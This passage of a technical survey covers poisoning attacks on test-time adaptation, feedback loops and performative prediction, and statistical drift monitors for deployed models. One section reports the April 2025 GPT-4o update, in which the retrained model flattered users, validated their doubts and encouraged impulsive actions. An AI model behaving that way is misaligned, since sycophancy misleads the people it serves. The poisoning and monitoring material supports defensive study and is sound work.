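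Limiting the attacker's share helped both methods, but nothing suggests that the damage to TENT has a low upper limit, as it does for the centroid detector. A 10 percent cap would have kept the centroid detector's mean from moving more than about a ninth of a radius, while the same share nearly doubled TENT's error rate. Operators of a model like TENT cannot use the centroid formula to set a safe cap and would have to find one by testing.

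Su and colleagues also tested which safeguards helped when half the data were poisoned. They started with plain entropy minimisation, which had error rates of 54.1 and 73.9 percent under their two attacks, and added the safeguards one at a time.

| Method | Error under attack 1 | Error under attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Ignoring inputs with very uncertain predictions | 46.2% | 35.9% |
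| Also learning from randomly altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also averaging updates slowly over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Also resetting randomly chosen parameters to their original values | 20.4% | 20.3% |

Combining all the safeguards brought the error rate back to about its level without an attack. Su and colleagues say slow averaging helps because it stops the model from changing too quickly, which agrees with the centroid analysis. But they added it after two other safeguards had removed most of the damage, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much slower updating would help on its own.

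The results are also evidence against a strict trade-off between adapting well and resisting poisoning. Without an attack, CoTTA made fewer errors than TENT on CIFAR10-C, and its error rate stayed below 21 percent under every attack in the study. A method can learn a lot from clean inputs and little from poisoned ones if it can detect the poisoned inputs or limit their influence. The trade-off is strict only for detectors that, like the centroid detector, give every accepted point the same weight.

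These safeguards may work less well on other data or against new attacks. On images with 100 categories instead of ten, Su and colleagues' attack raised SAR's error rate from 31.6 to 56.1 percent when half the data were poisoned. Su and colleagues also tested the full combination of safeguards only against their two existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about the combination might design a more effective attack.

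However, even their more realistic attacker could change every pixel by up to 30 percent of its range. A fraudster has less freedom, because a planted payment has to go through a real merchant and requires money or a stolen card. Experiments on payment data would have to include these constraints before a company could use the results to choose a cap or an updating speed.

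## Feedback loops between a system and its data

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from, or the data people use to judge it. The system's own decisions influence its training data every day without anyone intending it, whereas an attacker has to make an effort to do so.

### How a loop closes

Decisions can determine which outcomes are observed, as when the fraud screen declines a payment or a lender refuses a loan. This kind of feedback loop can occur without changing anyone's behavior, because the decisions affect the data used to train the next model.

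Predictions can also change the outcome itself. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely.

People can also respond to the model by changing their behavior or by leaving. Some loan applicants open extra credit lines to look safer. If a voice assistant often misunderstands people with a foreign accent, they stop using it, and the next version has fewer such voices to learn from.

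Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what a decision affects: which people the system encounters, their actual characteristics, their recorded characteristics, their outcomes, or which cases enter the training data. They also note that an effect on outcomes forms a loop only if those outcomes return to the system. For example, if a bank's interest rates cause defaults but the bank never retrains or re-evaluates its model, there is no feedback loop.

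Feedback loops can make a model better or worse. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a video platform lost every user to whom it recommended nothing, and new users tended to resemble those who had stayed. The less interested of two groups shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users. In another simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the bias disappeared because each recommendation produced new, accurate data on what those users clicked. The first loop lacked this correction because it removed the users the model had misjudged.

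### Predictive policing

The best-known selection loop comes from police software that predicts where crime will happen. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this loop with an urn model. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its mathematics applies to any system that learns only from the places it selects for observation.

The urn contains a ball for every recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their one officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that color.

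If both areas have the same crime rate, the police never find that out, because the long-run share of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the share of patrols in the area with more crime approaches 100 percent. For example, if the chance of discovering a crime on a visit is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B should receive only 52 percent of patrols but eventually receives nearly all of them.

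This result can take a very long time to emerge. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, average growth rates imply that B's share is only about 53 percent after ten years of daily patrols. Forgetting speeds this up because recent patrols then make up more of the record. Ensign and colleagues modeled two areas of Oakland, California, in a simulation where each ball had a 1 percent chance of vanishing each day. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

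Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not remove the error entirely. However, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60 percent of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7 percent than to 100 percent.

One remedy for feedback loops in predictive policing is to discard some of the discovered crimes from the data. Suppose the police spend 90 percent of their days in area A and 10 percent in area B, and the true crime rates are equal. They will discover nine times as many crimes in A. If they keep only 10 percent of the records from A and 90 percent of those from B, the two areas contribute equally. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities used at the time, predictions varied widely between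 runs without this filter but stayed around the correct shares with it.

The remedy assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime records are skewed by area and type of crime, and that the remedy might therefore fail. The remedy also needs some patrols in every area. A fraud screen that declines every payment above its cutoff has no outcomes from those payments to reweight.

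### A loop in numbers

When predictions change outcomes, a model can become accurate by making itself right. Suppose a video platform predicts how many hours a day people will spend watching a video, and promotes videos with high predictions. Without promotion, people would watch this one for 10 hours. Each predicted hour adds e hours of viewing:

mean outcome = 10 + e × prediction.

At each retraining, the platform's new prediction is the last mean it observed. The platform trained the first model before promoting anything, so that model predicts 10.

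| Round | Prediction (e = 0.5) | Outcome (e = 0.5) | Prediction (e = 1.1) | Outcome (e = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 21 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 33.1 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 46.4 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 159.4 | 185.3 |

With e = 0.5, predictions settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The forecast error is then zero, although viewing has doubled, so a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would detect no problem. The loop helps if the platform's goal is to increase viewing, but if the platform uses the prediction to measure how good the video is, that measure is twice as high as it should be.

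With e = 1.1, both numbers grow without limit. The error also grows, from 11 hours in the first round to 26 in the tenth, so a monitor of the error in hours would eventually raise an alarm. But the error falls from 52 to 14 percent of the outcome, so a monitor of percentage error would show steady improvement during the runaway growth. In practice the growth would stop when the platform ran out of viewers, but by then the prediction would measure little except promotion.

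### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. The performative risk is the expected loss on that distribution:

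PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case with its inputs and outcome. This is the ordinary expected loss, except that changing the model now changes the data as well.

Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, such as the prediction of 20 hours. An optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk, which accounts for how each model would change the data.

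The two can differ, as in this simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose that forecasting a probability of 0.5 + θ for heads makes the real probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and that the loss is the squared error.

| | Forecast | Real probability of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point (θ = 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point (θ = 0.33) | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

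The stable forecast is exactly right, but the optimal forecast has a lower loss even though it is too high, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A bank could lower its prediction error in the same way, by pushing risky borrowers closer to certain default. The word "optimal" is therefore misleading unless the loss function also counts the harm from the outcomes.

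An optimal point is also harder to verify than a stable one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking a stable point requires only the data that the model itself produces, while checking an optimal point requires knowing how every other possible model would perform on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two points lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, so a stable model is then nearly optimal.

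### The condition for convergence

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here, changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and more curvature limits how far the best model moves when the data change. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

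Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this factor is below 1. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of e, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1.

Retraining can fail if the condition does not hold, and for a loss without curvature it can fail even when the data respond very weakly to the model. It can also fail if the response is abrupt. Suppose 40 percent of a group of patients return to the hospital if they get no follow-up care and 20 percent return if they do, and the hospital offers follow-up when the predicted risk exceeds 30 percent. The first model predicts 40 percent, so the hospital offers follow-up and 20 percent return. The retrained model predicts 20 percent, so the hospital stops offering follow-up and 40 percent return. The cycle repeats, and no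 prediction is stable. A model that takes follow-up as an input could avoid this by predicting the risk with and without it.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis of 84 works, contrasts self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions. Its self-negating example is hospital readmission, where successful follow-up prevents the predicted event. A model retrained on the good results will then underestimate the risk for patients who get no follow-up. The self-fulfilling example is a model that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, the patient dies, and retraining confirms an estimate that may have been too high. The model's measured accuracy can rise as a result, which makes the self-fulfilling error harder to notice.

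Fybish and Susnjak also collect objections to repeated retraining. Retraining can settle at a point with a high loss, reach different points from different starting models, or favor majority groups. Most proposed improvements depend on mathematical assumptions about the loss or how people respond, which few companies could check in advance.

### Retraining under strong feedback

Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee covers only weak feedback. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can also work when feedback is strong, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In the video example, this stable signal is the 10 hours that people would watch anyway.

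The method adds a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction to the loss, which keeps predictions small. Each retraining then produces

new prediction = (10 + e × old prediction)/(1 + δ),

and this converges if the size of e is less than 1 + δ. With e = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, predictions no longer run away but settle at 25. They are too low, because people watch 10 + 1.1 × 25 = 37.5 hours. A second video that people would watch for 20 hours without promotion settles at 50. The levels are wrong, but the second video gets twice the prediction of the first, which matches the underlying signal.

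The penalty can also undo an early mistake. Suppose the first model predicts 200 hours for the weaker video and 20 for the stronger one. The weaker video stays ahead forever without the penalty, but with it the stronger video overtakes after seven retrainings. Hardt proves that if only the ranking matters, rescaling all predictions to the same overall size after each retraining also works, however strong the positive feedback, though it takes longer when the feedback is stronger.

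Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90 percent on a platform's ranking and 10 percent on quality, retraining will settle on quality. That holds if promotion helps every item by the same factor, which seems unlikely. Suppose people would watch video A for 20 hours and video B for 15 without promotion, and each predicted hour adds e hours of viewing. If e is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, perhaps because B has a more tempting title, then without a penalty A settles at 20/0.8 = 25 hours and B at 15/0.5 = 30. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and under them the stable predictions need not follow the underlying signal. The main results also assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern.

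The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on text written by their predecessors. If 90 percent of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10 percent is real text, the model's difference from the real text shrinks by a tenth each round. A small but steady supply of data that the model did not influence can therefore stabilize the loop.

### Model-caused drift and outside drift

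Some drift would occur even if the model stayed the same, but much of this theory assumes it would not. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call changes caused by the model performative drift and all others intrinsic drift. They point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish the two, since both appear as a change in the data.

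Hardt derives a simple way to measure feedback by comparing predictions across successive retrainings. In the video example with e = 0.5, the first three predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5. The second increase is half the first, so e is 0.5, and the underlying signal is 17.5 − 0.5 × 15 = 10 hours. The platform could therefore discover that promotion accounts for part of the viewing. But the method assumes that the underlying signal doesn't drift. If the signal rises from 10 to 11 hours before the second retraining, the third prediction is 18.5, and the same calculation gives e = 0.7 and a signal of 8 hours. The method also can't be used once the predictions have settled, because it relies on changes between them.

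A more reliable test is to vary the predictions on purpose and check whether the data change in response. Gower-Winter and colleagues' detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, such as "fraud" for small payments and "genuine" for large ones, and after a while swaps the labels. If a type of case repeatedly becomes more or less common depending on the label it receives, the predictions are influencing the data.

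In simulations, the detector found strong effects reliably but often missed weak ones when the trials were short. It raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs where the model caused no drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but that rate is high for a test with a significance threshold of 1 percent. The test also requires the system to make deliberate mistakes. If the fraud screen applied such a pattern to 1,000 payments a day, it would decline about 500 genuine ones. At €5 each, that would cost roughly €2,500 a day. A company could reduce the cost by varying only decisions close to the cutoff.

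Outside drift and feedback also interact. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t is its share. If this share never falls below α, the condition for keeping up with the stable point becomes ε < γ/[(1 − α)β], which is easier to meet.

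For example, let e = 1.1 again, but suppose 20 percent of the viewing data come from an app without promotion, where people watch for 10 hours. The observed mean is 0.8 × (10 + 1.1 × prediction) + 0.2 × 10, or 10 + 0.88 × prediction. The predictions no longer grow without limit, but they settle at a high value, about 83 hours. They also become sensitive to outside changes. If viewing in the app rises from 10 to 15 hours, the observed mean at first rises by only one hour, but the settled prediction rises by more than eight.

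Lee and Zrnic tested the theory on credit records of 30,000 people, simulating borrowers who adjusted their data to improve their scores. A larger share of borrowers unaffected by the model improved retraining when their data stayed the same, but made the results worse when their data changed at random in every round, because each new model was fitted to data that were already out of date. Fresh data that the model has not influenced are therefore most useful when they change slowly compared with the retraining interval.

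Retraining can also alter the drift it responds to. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) simulated borrowers who kept adjusting their records to suit the current credit model, so every retraining changed the direction of the drift. A model that was always retrained on fully labelled data stayed about 72 percent accurate, while a frozen one fell from 72 to 63 percent over ten rounds. Makowski and colleagues suggest retraining less often when labels are scarce, because drift in a constant direction is easier to correct. The evidence for this is thin, since the frozen model lost about the same accuracy whether or not the direction changed, and only models with an added correction for drift did better when the direction stayed constant.

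### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A feedback loop can also run through people's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

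Offline evaluations of OpenAI's new model generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the launch checks did not measure sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

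The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the model was tested partly on the same measure used to train it. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of user satisfaction, just as the forecast of 20 hours does well on a test of forecast error. The expert testers, whose doubts proved justified, had a separate standard in OpenAI's written principles for the model's behavior.

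In this case, a chat assistant was updated through training on feedback, not through continuous online learning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it trained and tested each one before launch. A chat assistant also does not produce scores or forecasts as an adaptive analytics system does. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

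OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but otherwise long-term satisfaction would have the same bias as short-term feedback.

### When loops damp errors and when they amplify them

Engineers often call a loop positive if it reinforces a change and negative if it counteracts one. Pagan and colleagues warn against assuming that positive loops are unstable and negative loops are stable. The video example illustrates why if e is also allowed to be negative. A negative e describes cases such as a forecast of heavy traffic that keeps drivers away from a road.

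| e | Effect of a one-time error in the model | Final effect of a lasting outside rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | Swings back and forth and grows | Never settles |
| −0.5 | Swings back and forth and dies out | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | Dies out quickly | 2 |
| 0.9 | Dies out over about 20 retrainings | 10 |
| 1.1 | Grows | Grows without limit |

When e lies between −1 and 1, the loop eventually multiplies a lasting outside change by 1/(1 − e). A loop with e = 0.9 meets the convergence condition and corrects the model's own errors, but multiplies every lasting outside change by ten. Convergence alone is therefore a weak safety test, and it is better to estimate how far e is from 1.

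Slower updating can stop a loop that overshoots, but it only delays a runaway. Suppose the platform averages each new forecast equally with the old one. With e = −1.1, an error shrinks to a twentieth of its size at each retraining instead of growing by 10 percent. With e = 1.1, the error still grows, by 5 percent instead of 10. With e = 0.5, predictions still settle at 20, so slower updating does not remove the distortion. To reduce the distortion, the platform has to weaken the link between prediction and outcome, for example by limiting promotion, or measure viewing where there is no promotion.

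Fybish and Susnjak propose that organizations rate each use of a model on how strongly its predictions affect the data and how serious the consequences are, with three levels for each. This conceptual tool can help a company decide where to look first, but the ratings are based on intuition and cannot replace an estimate of e.

The fraud screen probably contains a negative loop with a long delay. When the screen learns to catch gift-card fraud, the ring stops using gift cards. But once the old examples have left the 90-day training window, the ring can go back to gift cards. Keeping a permanent sample of old frauds in the training data would make this cycle less likely.

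## Detecting failure when outcomes are known

Once outcomes arrive, a company can compare them with the system's decisions and estimate the expected loss directly. A monitor should raise an alarm soon after that loss exceeds the stated tolerance, and rarely at other times. These aims conflict because a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms after chance runs of errors, but requiring more evidence before an alarm lets bad decisions continue for longer.

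Published detection delays can be misleading without the share of changes that the detector missed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) averages the delay only over the changes that a detector found, so a detector that misses most changes can still have a short average delay.

Suppose the fraud screen approves 100 payments a day at newly signed merchants, for which it has little history. Normally 5 percent of these payments prove fraudulent, and the company tolerates an error rate of up to 7 percent. Then fraudsters discover the new merchants, and the rate rises to 12 percent.

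### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, compares the current error rate with its best past value. After i labelled cases, it calculates the error rate p and the standard deviation

s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

The method stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p(min) and s(min). It gives a warning when p + s reaches p(min) + 2 · s(min), and declares drift when p + s reaches p(min) + 3 · s(min). The system then trains a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls again before p + s reaches the drift level, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

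With a 5 percent error rate over 1,000 cases, s is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The warning level is then 6.4 percent and the drift level 7.1 percent. If the error rate on new cases rises to 12 percent, p + s passes the drift level after about 245 of them. The overall error rate p is only 6.4 percent at that point because it averages over old and new cases.

The method detects drift more slowly after a longer history. After 10,000 cases at 5 percent, the drift level falls to 5.7 percent, but the old cases dilute the new ones so much that detection takes about 660 new cases. The method also has no setting for the company's tolerance. With this history, a lasting rise to 6 percent would eventually count as drift, although the company accepts up to 7 percent.

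The best past value may also have been due to luck. If the method starts comparing after 30 decisions and all of them were correct, the best value is zero and the next error sets off the alarm. At a 5 percent error rate, about one run in five starts with 30 correct decisions.

Gama and colleagues tested the method on eight artificial datasets and on records from an Australian electricity market. It cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1 to 0.2 percent on one artificial dataset, but it barely helped the perceptron, a simpler model, on most of the artificial datasets. On the electricity data, a decision tree using the method predicted the last day's price movements with an error rate of 10.4 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for a tree trained on all the data. The method never declared drift on a census dataset from a single point in time, which Gama and colleagues took as evidence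 that it resists false alarms.

### ADWIN

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) checks for change within a window of recent results. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess in advance how quickly the data change.

1. Add each new result to the window, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compare the two error rates.
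3. If the rates at any split differ by more than a limit, drop the oldest results and compare again.
4. If no split exceeds the limit, keep everything and let the window grow.

Dropping old results counts as an alarm. A simple version of the limit, for an older part with n₀ cases, a newer part with n₁ cases and a false alarm probability δ, is

limit = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(2/δ)/2].

With δ = 0.002, the error rates of two parts of 1,000 cases each have to differ by 8.3 percentage points, so a rise from 5 to 12 percent would not be enough. The newer part would have to grow to about 2,400 cases. If the older part had 10,000 cases, about 760 new ones would be enough. A long stable history therefore lets ADWIN detect a change after fewer new cases, because it makes the estimate of the old error rate more precise without diluting the new one. These figures only illustrate the pattern. The actual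 algorithm needs a stricter limit because it tries many splits, but it can also use the low variance of rare errors.

ADWIN raises an alarm whether the mean error rate rises or falls, so a company that wants alerts only when performance worsens has to ignore alarms in which the newer error rate is lower.

### How the detectors perform

*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes ADWIN as widely considered the gold standard among detectors that track errors. Recent benchmark results are less favorable. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran both detectors on an artificial stream with gradual changes, using the errors of three models. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and its adaptive version replaces outdated branches.

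| Model | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | Drift Detection Method | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | Drift Detection Method | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | Drift Detection Method | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

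At 100 labels a day, ADWIN's false alarms would come every 44 to 97 days. For the Drift Detection Method, the interval would range from two weeks to more than six years, depending only on the model. A company therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on its own model and past data rather than take it from a published benchmark. The detector with the shortest delay in the table also missed 80 percent of the changes.

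In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) found that the Drift Detection Method, at its default settings, raised an alarm in 80 percent of runs on data that never changed. No other setting Oda tried eliminated these false alarms. ADWIN missed 60 percent of the changes in one artificial stream. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the benchmark used only ten runs per stream and served to promote a new detector. Still, they fit the wide variation that Iovine and colleagues found. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) wrote that current detectors are prone to false alarms but rarely miss drift, and the newer results support only the first claim.

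### Why repeated testing misleads

Frequent testing causes some false alarms. When nothing is wrong, a test at the 5 percent level still raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the company runs it on fresh data every day, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365). The chance of at least one passes 50 percent within two weeks.

ADWIN's guarantee also applies to each check separately. In Menelaus, a software library for drift detection, the default δ is 0.002 and ADWIN checks for drift every 32 cases. At 100 labels a day, that makes about 1,140 checks and up to 2.3 false alarms a year. At 100,000 labels a day, the same settings allow up to six false alarms a day.

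Collecting more data before each new test doesn't stop repeated testing from producing too many false alarms. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of random results with a constant mean and recalculated an ordinary lower confidence bound as each sequence grew. The bound should have exceeded the true mean in only 10 percent of sequences. It met that limit when they checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they checked continuously, the share quickly rose above 10 percent.

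A company can limit false alarms from repeated checks by dividing the permitted chance of a false alarm among them. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests to 5 percent, it would allow each test a chance of 0.05/365, or about 0.014 percent. This is valid but stricter than necessary when the tests share data, because today's result is then largely the same as yesterday's. In the simulation, such corrections gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

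### Tests that permit continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas start from the distinction between harmful and benign change. Let R(S) be the expected loss on the original data, R(T) the expected loss in use and ε the tolerance. The test decides between

H₀: R(T) ≤ R(S) + ε (no harmful shift) and
H₁: R(T) > R(S) + ε (harmful shift).

Neither loss is known exactly, so the monitor calculates an upper confidence bound U on the original loss and, after t new labels, a lower confidence bound L(t) on the current one. It raises an alarm when

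L(t) > U + ε.

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning they hold at every t simultaneously, whereas an ordinary confidence bound holds only at a sample size chosen in advance. If H₀ is true, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, no matter how often anyone checks it. The proof requires a bounded loss but no particular kind of drift. A company can also replace U + ε with a fixed threshold, such as the 7 percent in the fraud example.

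One way to build such a test is to bet against H₀. The monitor starts with an imaginary €1. For each label it receives, it multiplies the money by 1.93 if the decision was an error and by 0.93 if it was correct. At an error rate of exactly 7 percent, the average factor is 0.07 × 1.93 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 1, so the game is fair. At a lower rate, the monitor loses money on average. The money in a fair game is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If the monitor raises an alarm at €20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent.

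If the error rate rises to 12 percent, 100 labels with 12 errors turn €1 into about €4.50, and 200 labels with 24 errors turn it into about €20.20. Fixed factors like these work badly for small increases. At an error rate of 8 percent, 100 labels with 8 errors shrink €1 to about €0.24. Practical methods therefore adjust the size of each bet to earlier results. A confidence sequence comes from placing such bets against every possible error rate and keeping the rates that the bets have not yet ruled out.

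A martingale test can also check the assumption that nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such tests less useful for detecting harm, because the tests gave similar results under slow benign drift and slow harmful drift, and could not detect a shift that was already present when monitoring began.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others, and shifted or distorted a third set. Only the shifted digits consistently raised an alarm, although they look the least damaged to a person. A monitor that ranked changes by how strange the images look might have ranked the shift as the least serious.

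### How long detection takes

The company waits 60 days for disputes on payments at new merchants, instead of the usual 30, because more of them arrive late. After that, 100 labels arrive each day. The time to detection is

label delay + labels needed / labels per day.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower confidence bound for a planned sample of n labels: the observed error rate minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 5 percent and an observed rate of 12 percent, this bound reaches 7 percent when

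n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600.

The company would need six days of labels and would detect the problem about 66 days after it began. A version of the same bound that allows continuous checking needs about 1,400 labels. Methods that use the low variance of rare errors need far fewer, as the betting example shows.

| Method | One planned check | Continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding-type bound | 600 labels, day 66 | 1,400 labels, day 74 |
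| Method that uses the low variance | about 70 labels, day 61 | about 200 labels, day 62 |

Continuous checking requires two to three times as many labels in both rows, but the choice of method affects the number more. The figures are typical values, and an unlucky sample would require more labels. They also assume that the company knows its threshold exactly. If uncertainty about the original error rate halved the five-point gap between 7 and 12 percent, the Hoeffding bound would need four times as many labels.

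Oda also compared a betting test with repeated ordinary tests. The betting test was slower, but its answers were better than chance. The paper reports an additional delay of 20 percent, but one of its figures shows delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long for clear changes. In borderline cases, the repeated tests gave an answer in 63 percent of runs, and those answers split about evenly between the two options.

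Even so, most of the delay in the fraud example comes from waiting for labels rather than from the statistics. By day 66 the screen has approved 462 additional fraudulent payments, at seven a day, and 420 of them came before the first useful label. Oda measured the same effect. Delaying all labels by 1,000 cases moved detection from 1,300 to 2,300 cases after the change, and delaying them by 2,000 moved it to 3,300.

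Small increases in the error rate take much longer to detect, because the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the increase. If the error rate rises only to 8 percent, the Hoeffding bound requires about 15,000 labels, which take 150 days to arrive. The damage also builds up more slowly, at three additional frauds a day instead of seven.

If a company retrains an adaptive system weekly and labels arrive 60 days after each prediction, each new label is for a prediction made by a model that the company has since replaced about eight times. An alarm is therefore evidence about the retraining process as a whole, and engineers still have to test whether the current model has the same fault.

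### Adding labels made by a model

Labels are often expensive and slow to obtain. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (February 2026) proposed combining a few true labels with many generated by another model. The generated labels alone would give a biased result, so the method uses the cases with true labels to measure the bias and subtract it.

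Suppose a second model labels 1,500 payments, and by its labels the screen got 9 percent wrong. It also labels 100 payments whose outcomes the company knows. There, its labels imply an error rate of 8 percent, but the true rate is 12 percent. The second model has missed four points, so the corrected estimate is 9 + (12 − 8) = 13 percent. In general,

estimate = η · (loss by model-made labels, unlabelled cases) + (true loss − η · loss by model-made labels, labelled cases).

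The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the second model. Zhang and colleagues calculate it from earlier data, so it rises when the model-made losses track the true ones and falls towards zero when they don't. The estimate is unbiased whatever the quality of the second model.

The method puts these estimates into a confidence sequence and uses the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level even if the second model is poor. A poor model can only slow detection, partly because the corrected estimates vary over a wider range than the true losses.

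In the experiments, one true label and 15 model-generated labels arrived at each step. The deployed models were an image classifier given increasingly noisy pictures and a small language model given increasingly difficult questions.

| Task | Loss exceeded the tolerance | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Questions | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

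The method saved about 40 true labels on the images and 30 on the questions, only 5 or 6 percent of all the true labels used. But it shortened the delay between the start of the harm and the alarm by 20 percent on the images and 12 percent on the questions. A stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, helped more, raising the alarm on the question task at about step 450. A third monitor, which used no true labels, never raised an alarm on the images.

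These savings would be worthwhile only where model-made labels cost very little, since the image monitor used about 11,400 of them to save 40 true ones. The main experiments also allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which is high for a system whose alarms lead to retraining. A stricter limit would delay alarms from both kinds of monitor.

The company could not use the method to avoid the fraud screen's 60-day delay, because the correction is valid only if the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same period, and today's payments have no true labels yet. The second model might miss a new type of fraud completely, and corrections from two months ago would not reveal that. The method would suit the company better if staff could investigate a small random sample of payments immediately.

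### What an average hides

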